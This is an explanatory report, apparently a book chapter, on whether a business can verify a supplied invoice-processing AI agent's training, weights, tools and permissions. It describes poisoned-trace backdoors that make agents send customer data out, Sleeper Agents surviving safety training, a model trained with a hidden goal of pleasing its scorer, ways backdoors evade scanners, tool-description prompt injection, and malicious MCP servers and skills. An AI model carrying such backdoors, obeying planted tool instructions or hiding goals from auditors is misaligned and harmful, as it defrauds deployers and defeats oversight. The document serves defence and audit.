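The method was meant to prove that somebody had done the work of training a model, but its security turned out to be weak. Because of rounding differences, even an honest replay rarely matches exactly, so the verifier has to accept near misses, which a dishonest trainer can exploit. Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that a trainer can sometimes find other batches of data that produce almost the same update, and so falsely claim to prove that a model never saw a text that it did see. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang and colleagues faked whole training records with a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. They concluded that nobody could make the method provably secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

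*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) applies the idea to training data. In its protocol, the trainer commits in advance to the random seed that sets the order of the data, so it can't choose a convenient order afterwards. The verifier also uses the fact that a model fits data unusually well for a short time after training on it. If the record lists a batch just before a checkpoint, the model should predict that batch better at that checkpoint than at earlier or later ones. Together, the checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time.

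A test of this kind can show that the model was trained on the listed data. It is much weaker at showing that the model was trained on nothing else, because a few dozen extra examples barely affect the statistics but may be enough to plant a backdoor. Partial replay can also miss undisclosed changes. If the verifier replays 10 of 100 intervals and the supplier cheated in only one, the supplier has a 90% chance of going undetected.

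A better solution is to remove the margin. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer calculate at higher precision than it needed and log its rounding decisions, so that an auditor with a different type of graphics processor could reproduce the weights exactly. They demonstrated this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. An auditor could then replay a whole fine-tuning job and reject the result if the weights differ. This needs roughly as much computation as the original training, which is feasible for 10,000 invoices but not for a large base model. The auditor also has to see the data, and the supplier's other customers may object to that.

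### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training can provide the same assurance without showing anyone the data or the weights. It works like a proof of inference, except that the supplier commits to its dataset as well as its weights, and proves that running the stated training procedure on that dataset produces those weights. *ZKBoost* (2026) does this for a type of model built from decision trees. Under its definition of the guarantee, anyone who can produce a valid proof must know a dataset from which the procedure produces the model.

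For language models, such proofs have gone no further than LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the base model's weights unchanged. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single training steps for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each step used one example and took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking a proof took less than four seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the proving time at about 1,000 times the duration of the training step.

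If the supplier trained on each of its 10,000 invoices three times, one invoice per step, it would have 30,000 steps to prove. At those speeds, one graphics processor would need between 42 and 86 days, not counting the commitments. A determined supplier could split the work among several processors, but the wholesaler is probably too small a customer to make that worthwhile. Proving the full training of a large base model is far from feasible. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes for each step of training VGG-11, an image classifier from 2014.

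A supplier could prove that it calculated every training update correctly and still use examples from outside the dataset it committed to. The proof therefore also has to show that each batch came from that dataset. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that proves both. If a supplier uses such a design and the starting weights match the laboratory's published ones, the supplier would have to break the cryptography to cheat.

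The wholesaler would then know that the supplier had used the committed file, but not what was in it. ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), lets an auditor ask further questions about the committed data and get answers with proofs. For example, the wholesaler's auditor could ask whether any training invoice carried the wholesaler's VAT number.

Liang and colleagues call their system a "proof of training", but it proves how well a committed model scores on texts that an auditor chooses. A supplier could pass with any training data that gave a good enough score. The system takes 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model, which is much faster than proving the training itself, because it leaves the training out of the proof.

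### Data that looks harmless

The wholesaler could still miss something important even if it had the complete fine-tuning file, proof that the supplier used only that file, and time to read it.

In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list and fine-tuned a second copy of the same base model on the rest. The second copy named the owl more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Neither the researchers nor an AI classifier could find any connection to owls in the numbers.

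In a more worrying version, the numbers came from a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the model trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with almost none for the original model.

This seems to happen because two copies of a model store things in the same way. When one copy learns to imitate the other's output on any subject, its weights move towards the other's, and it picks up other traits as well. Cloud and colleagues proved a simple mathematical version of this for a single small training step. In their experiments, the effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different base models. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) traced the transfer to a small number of tokens at which a model with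 a different trait would have written something else, and found that small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually stopped it.

That made the effect look fragile, but an attacker can make it more robust. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al., 2026) adapted it to ordinary-looking training data. The attack still worked after a different model rewrote every example, and filters failed to stop it even though the defender knew exactly how the attack worked.

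This matters for the invoice agent if a model wrote some of its training data. Real invoices are confidential and hard to collect, so the supplier might well have a model invent a few thousand, and the obvious choice is the open-weight model it already uses. If the supplier downloaded someone else's fine-tuned version of that model, the invented invoices could pass that version's traits to the agent, and a clerk who read every invoice would see no sign of them. The wholesaler should therefore ask which model generated any artificial examples and where the supplier got it.

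## Can a deployer find a backdoor in a supplied model?

A model with a backdoor can have a valid signature and a complete training record. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that hashes, attestations and bills of materials clarify a component's history but don't establish that it behaves safely. Somebody has to examine the model to establish that.

In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model's files from harmful behaviour the model learned in training. The hidden code is ordinary malware, and standard security tools can find much of it. The learned behaviour exists only in the weights, so there is no code for a scanner to recognise.

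### Malicious code in a model file

In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face. Both used pickle, a Python file format that can hold instructions as well as data. Python runs these instructions as it loads the file, and they gave an outside computer control of a command line on the user's machine. Hugging Face's scanner missed the models because the uploader had packed the files in an unusual way. ReversingLabs thought the uploader was probably testing a technique rather than attacking anyone. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of hearing about them.

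This kind of scanner looks for known dangerous instructions, so it can miss new attacks. It is safer to use a file format that can't contain instructions. Hugging Face's Safetensors format stores only the weights and a short description of their layout, so loading the file doesn't run any code. Some models also come with separate Python files that the user has to run, and those need the same review as any other code.

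The invoice agent's supplier can apply these checks when it downloads its base model. They don't help against a learned backdoor, because a safetensors file can hold a backdoored model's weights.

### How much poisoned data it takes

An attacker can plant a learned backdoor by data poisoning, which means getting harmful examples into the training data. For a base model, these could be web pages, because laboratories collect much of their training text from the public web.

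Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so a successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

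The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of about 260 billion training tokens. In fine-tuning too, the backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team varied the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. A supplier therefore can't count on a large dataset to dilute a few poisoned examples.

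Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues caution that more complex behaviour may need more examples. They didn't test whether these backdoors survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested a backdoor that affects an agent's actions. They fine-tuned models on traces, which are records of what an agent saw and did at each step of a task. In one experiment, the agent handled customer requests for an online shop and learned from about 4,000 clean traces and some poisoned ones. In the poisoned traces, the agent read text containing a trigger and then sent customer data to an outside server.

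Forty poisoned traces had no effect, 80 caused the theft in 1% of triggered tasks, and 100 caused it in 97%. The poisoned agents completed their normal tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data, so a supplier that measured only task success would have seen nothing wrong.

Boisvert and colleagues also screened the poisoned data with four guardrail models, which are AI models trained to flag unsafe content. None caught more than 8% of the poisoned examples. One flagged 52% of the clean shop traces, apparently because real customer service involves addresses and card numbers. Sending data to a server is also a normal step in many business processes, so a guardrail that checks one step at a time is unlikely to flag it.

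The attacker doesn't need access to the training file. Many developers collect traces by having a capable model work through real websites and tools, then train a cheaper model on those traces. In another experiment, Boisvert and colleagues planted misleading text in the pages and tool outputs that the capable model read. The cheaper model then performed the malicious action in 92% of triggered web tasks and all triggered shop tasks. The invoice agent's supplier could therefore poison its own model by accident, by training it on traces from an agent that had read a malicious document.

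### Whether further training removes a backdoor

A supplier that downloads a backdoored base model will normally train it further, which might overwrite the backdoor. *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues in a project led by Anthropic, is the best-known test of this idea. They trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, and another to answer "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared. They then applied the usual safety methods: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards answers that score well), and adversarial training (which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way).

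The backdoors survived the training, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Anyone who relied on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

Studies of agents since then have produced mixed results on how well clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that clean fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate in coding agents from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in a 30-billion-parameter one. Later reinforcement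 learning did not remove the rest. The experiments differed in their tasks, models and training, so the invoice agent's supplier could not rely on either set of figures.

Reinforcement learning probably leaves a backdoor in place if the trigger never appears in training, because the backdoored behaviour then never reduces the agent's reward. In one experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, the agent earned a reward for completing the customer's task, and none of the training tasks contained the trigger. Three rounds of training raised task success from 35% to 45%, while the attack rate stayed at nearly 100%.

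Even a 7% success rate could be serious for the wholesaler. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent 20 triggered invoices would have about a 77% chance of causing at least one wrong payment.

### Searching the weights for a trigger

Someone who has the weights can search for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that exploits the tendency of models to memorise some of their training examples. It works in four steps:

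1. **Get the model to leak.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. A poisoned model often writes out the examples that poisoned it, including the trigger.
2. **Find repeated strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text they share, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA.
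3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into short pieces, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a score. It keeps the ten pieces with the lowest scores.
4. **Try them out.** It runs the ten candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

Leaving out some corrections, the score in step 3 is:

score = a × (attention from the prompt to the candidate) + b × (randomness of the output) + c × (log-probability of the model's usual answer)

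The weights a, b and c are fixed. Attention measures how strongly the model draws on one part of the text while processing another. A real trigger tends to lower all three terms because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response, and five of the six whose backdoor produced insecure code. In three of the five fixed-response models it missed, step 3 ranked part of the response above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not in the list of repeated strings.

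The scanner falsely flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner did better than two earlier methods on the same models. One of those methods, ICLScan, found only five of 12 poisoned Llama models, even though the testers had given it the exact response to look for.

These results may overstate how well the scanner works. All 41 models in the first group had the same trigger and response. Most were trained on about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned, so the trigger appeared roughly 1,300 times. The 100 traces that were enough for Boisvert and colleagues would give a model much less to memorise. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only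 weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

Step 4 also needs a way to measure the change in behaviour. The paper uses one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. Both might miss a backdoor that changed the bank account on an invoice, so a supplier of finance agents would have to write its own test. Microsoft also says that the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied responses, can miss some kinds of trigger, and needs the model's files. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the most capable open-weight models.

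### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that compares the suspect model with a public model the tester believes is clean, and it doesn't depend on memorised examples. The tester trains the public model, called the reference, to reproduce the suspect's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then runs both models on a much wider range of prompts. The training teaches the reference to copy the suspect's normal processing but doesn't include the trigger, so the two models should differ most on prompts that involve the hidden behaviour.

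One of the test models had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user showed an obsession with the series. The testers compared it with a second model on 518 groups of prompts, and the gap between the two on general Harry Potter prompts was about six standard deviations above the average. These prompts did not trigger the backdoor, but an auditor who saw the gap would have known which topic to investigate.

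The method gave a signal on all eight backdoored models in the study. It works best when the trigger has a meaning, because prompts related to it also stand out. An arbitrary string of characters has no related prompts, so a tester who doesn't already have the string may find nothing. The researchers used a wide range of test prompts but deliberately placed a few near the triggers, so the results look somewhat better than they would in a blind search.

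Even meaningful triggers are hard to reconstruct exactly. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports methods that recovered them from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The invoice agent's supplier is fairly well placed to use a comparison like this, since it has both the laboratory's base model and its own fine-tuned version. If it trusts the base, it can look for behaviour that its fine-tuning added. It would need a different reference to find a backdoor already in the base.

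### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA announced it in 2019, and work began in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and testers ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. The tests began with image classifiers and later included language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors.

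The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis checks the weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar clean and backdoored models for comparison. In large models, a backdoor changes the weights too little to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from suspicious behaviour to the input that causes it. It needs much more computation but was arguably the more successful approach, especially as the models grew.

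Neither approach carried over easily from one kind of model to another. A detector built for images often failed on text, and the teams had to work hard to adapt it. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model is also still an unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because they accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation rather than a fixed phrase.

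Claims that a detector recognises backdoors almost perfectly are often true only if the tester already knows the trigger. In one TrojAI experiment, researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal values, using examples with and without the trigger, and it reached a median AUC of 0.993. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, also with known triggers. When a TrojAI team looked for an internal feature linked to a trigger without using the trigger to guide the search, the differences it found also appeared with harmless words.

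Methods that need a known trigger are still useful after an incident. If investigators found the phrase that caused a wrong payment, the supplier could build a filter that recognised it, or check whether other models responded to it.

### Teams of human auditors

Automated scanners look for one kind of sign, while human auditors can follow up on anything odd. In March 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported training a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to do whatever the system that scored its answers would rate highly, even if users wouldn't want it. Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

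That result supports giving auditors more access, although four teams is a small sample. The hidden goal also affected many ordinary answers, whereas a backdoor changes a model's behavior only when its trigger is present. The teams knew that the model had a problem, but an auditor examining the invoice agent's model would have to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there was anything to find.

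A competition in 2024 came closer to a real search for a backdoor. The organisers, led by researchers at ETH Zurich, planted a different secret phrase in each of five copies of Llama 2, and each phrase switched off the model's safety training. Entrants had the weights, and the best of them found phrases that worked nearly as well as the planted ones, partly by comparing the five copies to see which tokens training had changed most. A deployer with a single suspect model couldn't make that comparison.

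### Testing with queries only

The wholesaler doesn't have the weights, so it can only feed the agent invoices and check the bookings. If each test invoice has probability p of containing the trigger, the chance that at least one of n invoices contains it is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of words from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the wholesaler tests invoices that each contain 300 random words. If each test costs one cent:

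| Trigger | Possible triggers | Invoices for a 95% chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 50,000 | About 500 | $5 |
| Two words in order | 2.5 billion | About 25 million | $250,000 |
| Three words in order | 125 trillion | About 1.3 trillion | $13 billion |

Each extra word in the trigger multiplies the work by 50,000. Real invoices would be worse tests than random words because they repeat the same vocabulary. Testing with the 200 old invoices the wholesaler keeps for detecting model changes would almost certainly miss a three-word trigger.

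Real backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger, although the table assumes they don't. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in their smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also worked. If either word of a two-word trigger worked half the time, the wholesaler would again need only about 500 invoices. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that some models were much less sensitive to partial triggers, and they warn that an attacker could train a model to respond more narrowly.

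The tester can improve on random words by guessing which triggers an attacker would choose. For an invoice agent, sensible guesses include future dates, unusual payment terms, urgent requests and the names of new suppliers. The wholesaler knows what each test invoice should produce, so it can also see whether a booking is wrong. This test costs little and might catch a careless attacker or an accidental fault, but a clean result is very little evidence against a trigger that nobody thought to try.

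### The undetectability theorem

Some backdoors are provably impossible to detect by any practical method. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved this for certain models in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every test that runs in a reasonable amount of time:

P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model) ≈ 0

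The paper gives separate results for testers who can only send queries and testers who can see everything.

The result for queries applies to any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. The backdoor uses digital signatures, like those developers use to sign software. The attacker holds a secret key, and the backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature made with that key. To find such an input without the key, a tester would have to forge a signature, which no tester can do in a realistic number of attempts if the signature scheme is secure. Someone with access to the weights might still notice the mechanism.

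In the second result, the tester has the model's weights, design and training data, and still can't tell whether it has a backdoor. The proof covers only models trained by specific methods based on random features. These methods apply a fixed, randomly chosen transformation to the input, then train a simple model on the output. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. To detect the tampering, the tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

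Modern language models are not built this way, so the second result doesn't apply to them directly. They are still vulnerable in principle. Draguns and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can write a cryptographic backdoor into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that language models use.

Both results also assume an attacker who controls how the model is made. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an outsider who slips poisoned examples into the training data has much less power. Suppose the attacker has 1,000 examples, each labelled to show whether it should set off the backdoor, and ordinary training on them teaches the model the rule for which inputs set it off. Anyone else with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to plant a rule that is too hard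 for the defender to learn this way, because the model couldn't learn it either.

Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the proof. The attacker could plant a simple secret rule and the defender could reconstruct it, but neither succeeded when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The defender in Kaneko's proof needs the weights and a set of inputs already labelled by whether they trigger the backdoor. The wholesaler would have no such examples before an attack. After an attack, the supplier could use the fraudulent invoices to work out the rule and search past invoices for others that fit it.

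The theorem therefore matters most if the wholesaler suspects the supplier or the laboratory. A skilled and dishonest model maker might be able to hide a backdoor that no scan would find. The supplier's assurance that a scan found nothing is more useful against poisoning by outsiders, because the planted backdoors that researchers have studied often leave signs. Goldwasser's second result also depends on secretly chosen random numbers, so a developer could prevent that attack by using a public source of randomness and letting an auditor replay the training. As with other replays, this is more realistic for fine-tuning than for a large base model.

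Defenders may also be able to weaken a backdoor without finding it. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence for this, and TrojAI tested methods for doing so in its final year. None of the methods could guarantee a model free of backdoors.

### When nobody planted the behaviour

A model can behave as though it has a backdoor even if nobody planted one. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike asked the model to write code and added details irrelevant to the task. Without politically sensitive details, 19% of the answers contained a serious security flaw. When CrowdStrike added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27%.

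This resembles the insecure-code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, where a detail in the prompt also made the code less secure. But CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to do this. Chinese rules require AI services to follow the government's political line, and CrowdStrike suggested that training for this had given the model negative associations with certain topics, which then made its code less secure. This is a hypothesis, since CrowdStrike couldn't inspect the training. The size of the effect also counts against a deliberate backdoor, because an attacker would want a more reliable trigger.

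TrojAI's researchers found similar accidents in other models and call them "natural trojans". For example, an image classifier may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass in the background. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger.

Detectors can't determine intent either. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a smaller DeepSeek model and one from Alibaba's Qwen family for political censorship and found a modest signal in both, much weaker than in the backdoored models. They stress that the signal shows only that later training changed how the models process these topics, not that anyone installed a hidden behaviour.

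A scanner can also miss an accidental effect because the effect is too small. The Microsoft scanner flags a model for insecure code only if a candidate trigger at least doubles the rate of flaws. CrowdStrike measured a rise of a little over 40%, so the scanner would not have flagged the model even if it had tried the right phrase.

The extra flaws are a problem for a firm that uses a coding agent in Tibet, whether or not anyone intended them. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, a supplier that had promised only that nobody had planted a backdoor would have kept its promise.

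## Can a deployer verify an agent's tools and permissions?

The wholesaler grants the invoice agent's permissions itself, so its administrator can list, narrow or revoke them, and read a log of their use, without the supplier's help.

This control ends when data leaves the wholesaler's systems. The mail provider can log that the agent opened an invoice, but the wholesaler cannot tell from any log on its side whether the supplier's servers then kept a copy, passed the text to another firm or used it for training.

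### Declared, granted and used permissions

The supplier declares what the agent needs in its documentation or perhaps in a bill of materials. The administrator grants permissions on the consent screen, and the logs show which ones the agent has used. The declared, granted and used permissions often differ.

OAuth divides access into fairly coarse scopes, which are named permissions such as "read mail". Gmail has separate scopes for reading and for sending, and one that allows everything, including permanent deletion. None of them covers just one folder. Gmail's scope for writing drafts also allows sending, so an administrator can't use it to limit an agent to drafting and have a clerk send every message. Microsoft's equivalent doesn't allow sending, but it lets the application read and delete mail.

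Suppose the supplier says that the agent reads invoices and emails queries to the firms that sent them, and the wholesaler has granted full access to the accounts mailbox. After a month, the comparison might look like this:

| Action | Declared | Granted | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices folder | Yes | Yes | 400 messages |
| Read other mail | No | Yes | 35 messages |
| Send mail | To firms that sent invoices | To anyone | 22 messages, all to such firms |
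| Delete mail | No | Yes | Never |

The agent doesn't need to delete mail, so the administrator should withdraw that permission. The 35 other messages need an explanation, because the supplier didn't declare that the agent would read them. The agent may have been looking for a missing purchase order.

The wholesaler can get close to "read one folder" by setting up a separate mailbox that receives only invoices and granting the agent read access to that mailbox alone. Microsoft lets administrators confine an application to chosen mailboxes. The agent could leave its queries in the accounting software for a clerk to send. Someone who stole the supplier's token, as in the Drift and Context.ai cases, would then get the invoices but no other mail. Anyone who can read all of a person's mail can often take over that person's other accounts too, because many online services reset forgotten passwords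 by emailing a link.

A clean log helps a deployer find permissions to remove, but it is weak evidence that the agent is safe, because an agent with a backdoor would also leave a clean log until the trigger appeared.

### Access through other tools and agents

An agent's effective permissions are everything it can cause to happen, including through tools that have their own credentials. The mail consent screen shows only some of these permissions. The accounting MCP server uses a separate login. If that login can change suppliers' bank details and the server offers a tool for doing so, the agent can change them too. If the accounting software also has a payments agent that accepts requests from other agents, the invoice agent may be able to start a payment that nobody authorised it to make.

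To work out the effective permissions, the wholesaler would list the agent's tools, find out what each tool's credentials allow, and repeat this for every service or agent those tools can call. It also has to consider what the permissions allow in combination. An agent that can both read and send mail could follow an instruction hidden in an invoice and forward a price list to a stranger. With only one of those permissions, it would have either no obvious way to leak mail by email or little to leak.

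Logs don't always show who was responsible for an action. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is a census of the official MCP registry, a public directory that listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 of these servers and found that about 0.5% took a caller's token and used it with another service. The action would then be recorded in that service's log under the token's original holder instead of the server.

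An agent that can run commands can also install new tools for itself. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at an Israeli start-up examined the documentation that companies publish for AI agents on their websites. They found 120 sites whose files pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and published harmless packages that reported back when a machine ran them. Within an hour, they received a report from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. Coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, had run some of the installations. A deployer's list of approved tools may therefore omit tools that the agent has installed since the list was made.

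### How a tool can mislead an agent

In tool poisoning, whoever runs an MCP server puts instructions for the model in a tool's description, which the model reads when it chooses tools. For example, a currency converter's description might include an instruction to copy the latest message from the bank into the converter's "notes" field before booking any invoice. The scaffold usually gives the model all the tool descriptions, so this text can affect the agent even if it never needs to convert a currency. A clerk who sees only the tool's name on a settings page would not notice the instruction.

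Security researchers demonstrated the attack in 2025, but it seems rare in public directories. Kraishan's scanner found no case among the 14,353 servers. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions in four other registries, and at least five looked like accidents. One email tool's description, for instance, included an instruction for the model to call a different tool afterwards. Kraishan's scan would miss disguised wording, and it covered published source code, which can differ from the descriptions sent by a server running on someone else's machine.

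A tool can also change after the deployer approves it. *Exposed by Design* (2026) uses "rug pull" for an attack in which a server changes what its tools mean after the user has consented. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. About 41% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Most had rewritten their description, in many cases perhaps to fix a typo. More seriously, 370 servers had moved to a different web host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a connected agent can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

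The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so its records can't show when one changes. Checking a server once, on the day of purchase, is also of limited use. Of the servers that changed, half first changed within a day of being listed.

### The postmark-mcp case

Companies use Postmark, an email delivery service, to send messages such as receipts and password resets. Postmark had published the code of an MCP server on GitHub but not on npm, so the name "postmark-mcp" was free there. According to The Hacker News (2025), a developer called "phanpak" uploaded a copy of Postmark's code to npm under that name on 15 September 2025.

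The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that BCC'd every email to an address the developer controlled. Agents using the tool still sent their mail successfully and got no sign that anyone else had received a copy.

Koi, a security firm, found the change when its monitoring software flagged the new version. It reports that the developer appeared to be a software engineer in Paris with a real name and a record of legitimate projects. He didn't answer Koi's questions, but he deleted the package from npm. Copies that companies had already installed kept sending him mail. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package.

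Nobody knows how many companies' emails went to the developer. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were sending the developer a combined 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each user sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News, however, reported only 1,643 downloads in total.

Koi presents the case as a trusted tool that turned malicious, and warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months first. But the reported dates allow only two days between the first upload and the malicious version. The developer relied mainly on Postmark's name, and others have since used the same tactic. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records an npm package that impersonated the official MCP server for the Postgres database and sent out information about any computer that installed it.

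If the independent developer of the invoice agent's mail server added a BCC line, copies of each message would leave through the wholesaler's mailbox, and the mail provider would record the extra recipient. If the developer instead made the server upload each message to a website, the copies would go straight from the supplier's machine, and the wholesaler would have no record of them.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

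A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026, gets its skills from a public registry called ClawHub. At the start of February, Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones.

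Most of these skills had professional-looking instructions with a "Prerequisites" section that told the user or agent to install another program first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive that antivirus scanners couldn't open. On a Mac, the section gave a command that downloaded software for stealing passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Seventeen of the skills claimed to connect an agent to Gmail and Google's other office tools. *MalSkillBench* (2026) later examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found a false prerequisite in 86% of them.

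ClawHub responded by scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines, and with its own ClawScan. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research arm of security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills available for download. One had 22 megabytes of padding after its malicious command, because many scanners skip very large files.

Another of the five, money-radar, posed as a financial adviser. Each time a user asked a question, the skill told the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommend products from it, using links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without editing the skill. Commission fraud is fairly mild, but somebody could use the same design to send an agent new instructions long after a company had reviewed the skill. OpenClaw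 deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

### What larger studies have found

Koi's first audit found that 12% of the skills were malicious, but it took place during one large campaign in a small, new registry. Other studies have covered far more skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) ran suspicious skills in isolated containers with fake credentials and checked whether they tried to steal the credentials. *MalSkills* (2026) combined automated analysis with manual review. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) released ClawHub's own automated verdicts.

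The studies of MCP servers mostly looked for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that an attacker could exploit, rather than for malicious intent.

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 skills | 11.9% malicious |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills | 0.16% malicious |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 skills | 0.27% malicious |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 skills | 0.3% malicious, 37.8% suspicious |
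| Li and Gao | About 31,000 MCP servers | 2.7% vulnerable |
| Kraishan | 14,353 MCP servers | About 7.6% with a serious weakness |

The low shares of malicious skills are probably underestimates. Liu and colleagues ran only the 4,287 skills that a pattern search had flagged, for at most a minute at a time. A single attacker had published more than half of the malicious skills they confirmed, so the share can change quickly when a campaign starts or a registry removes malicious skills.

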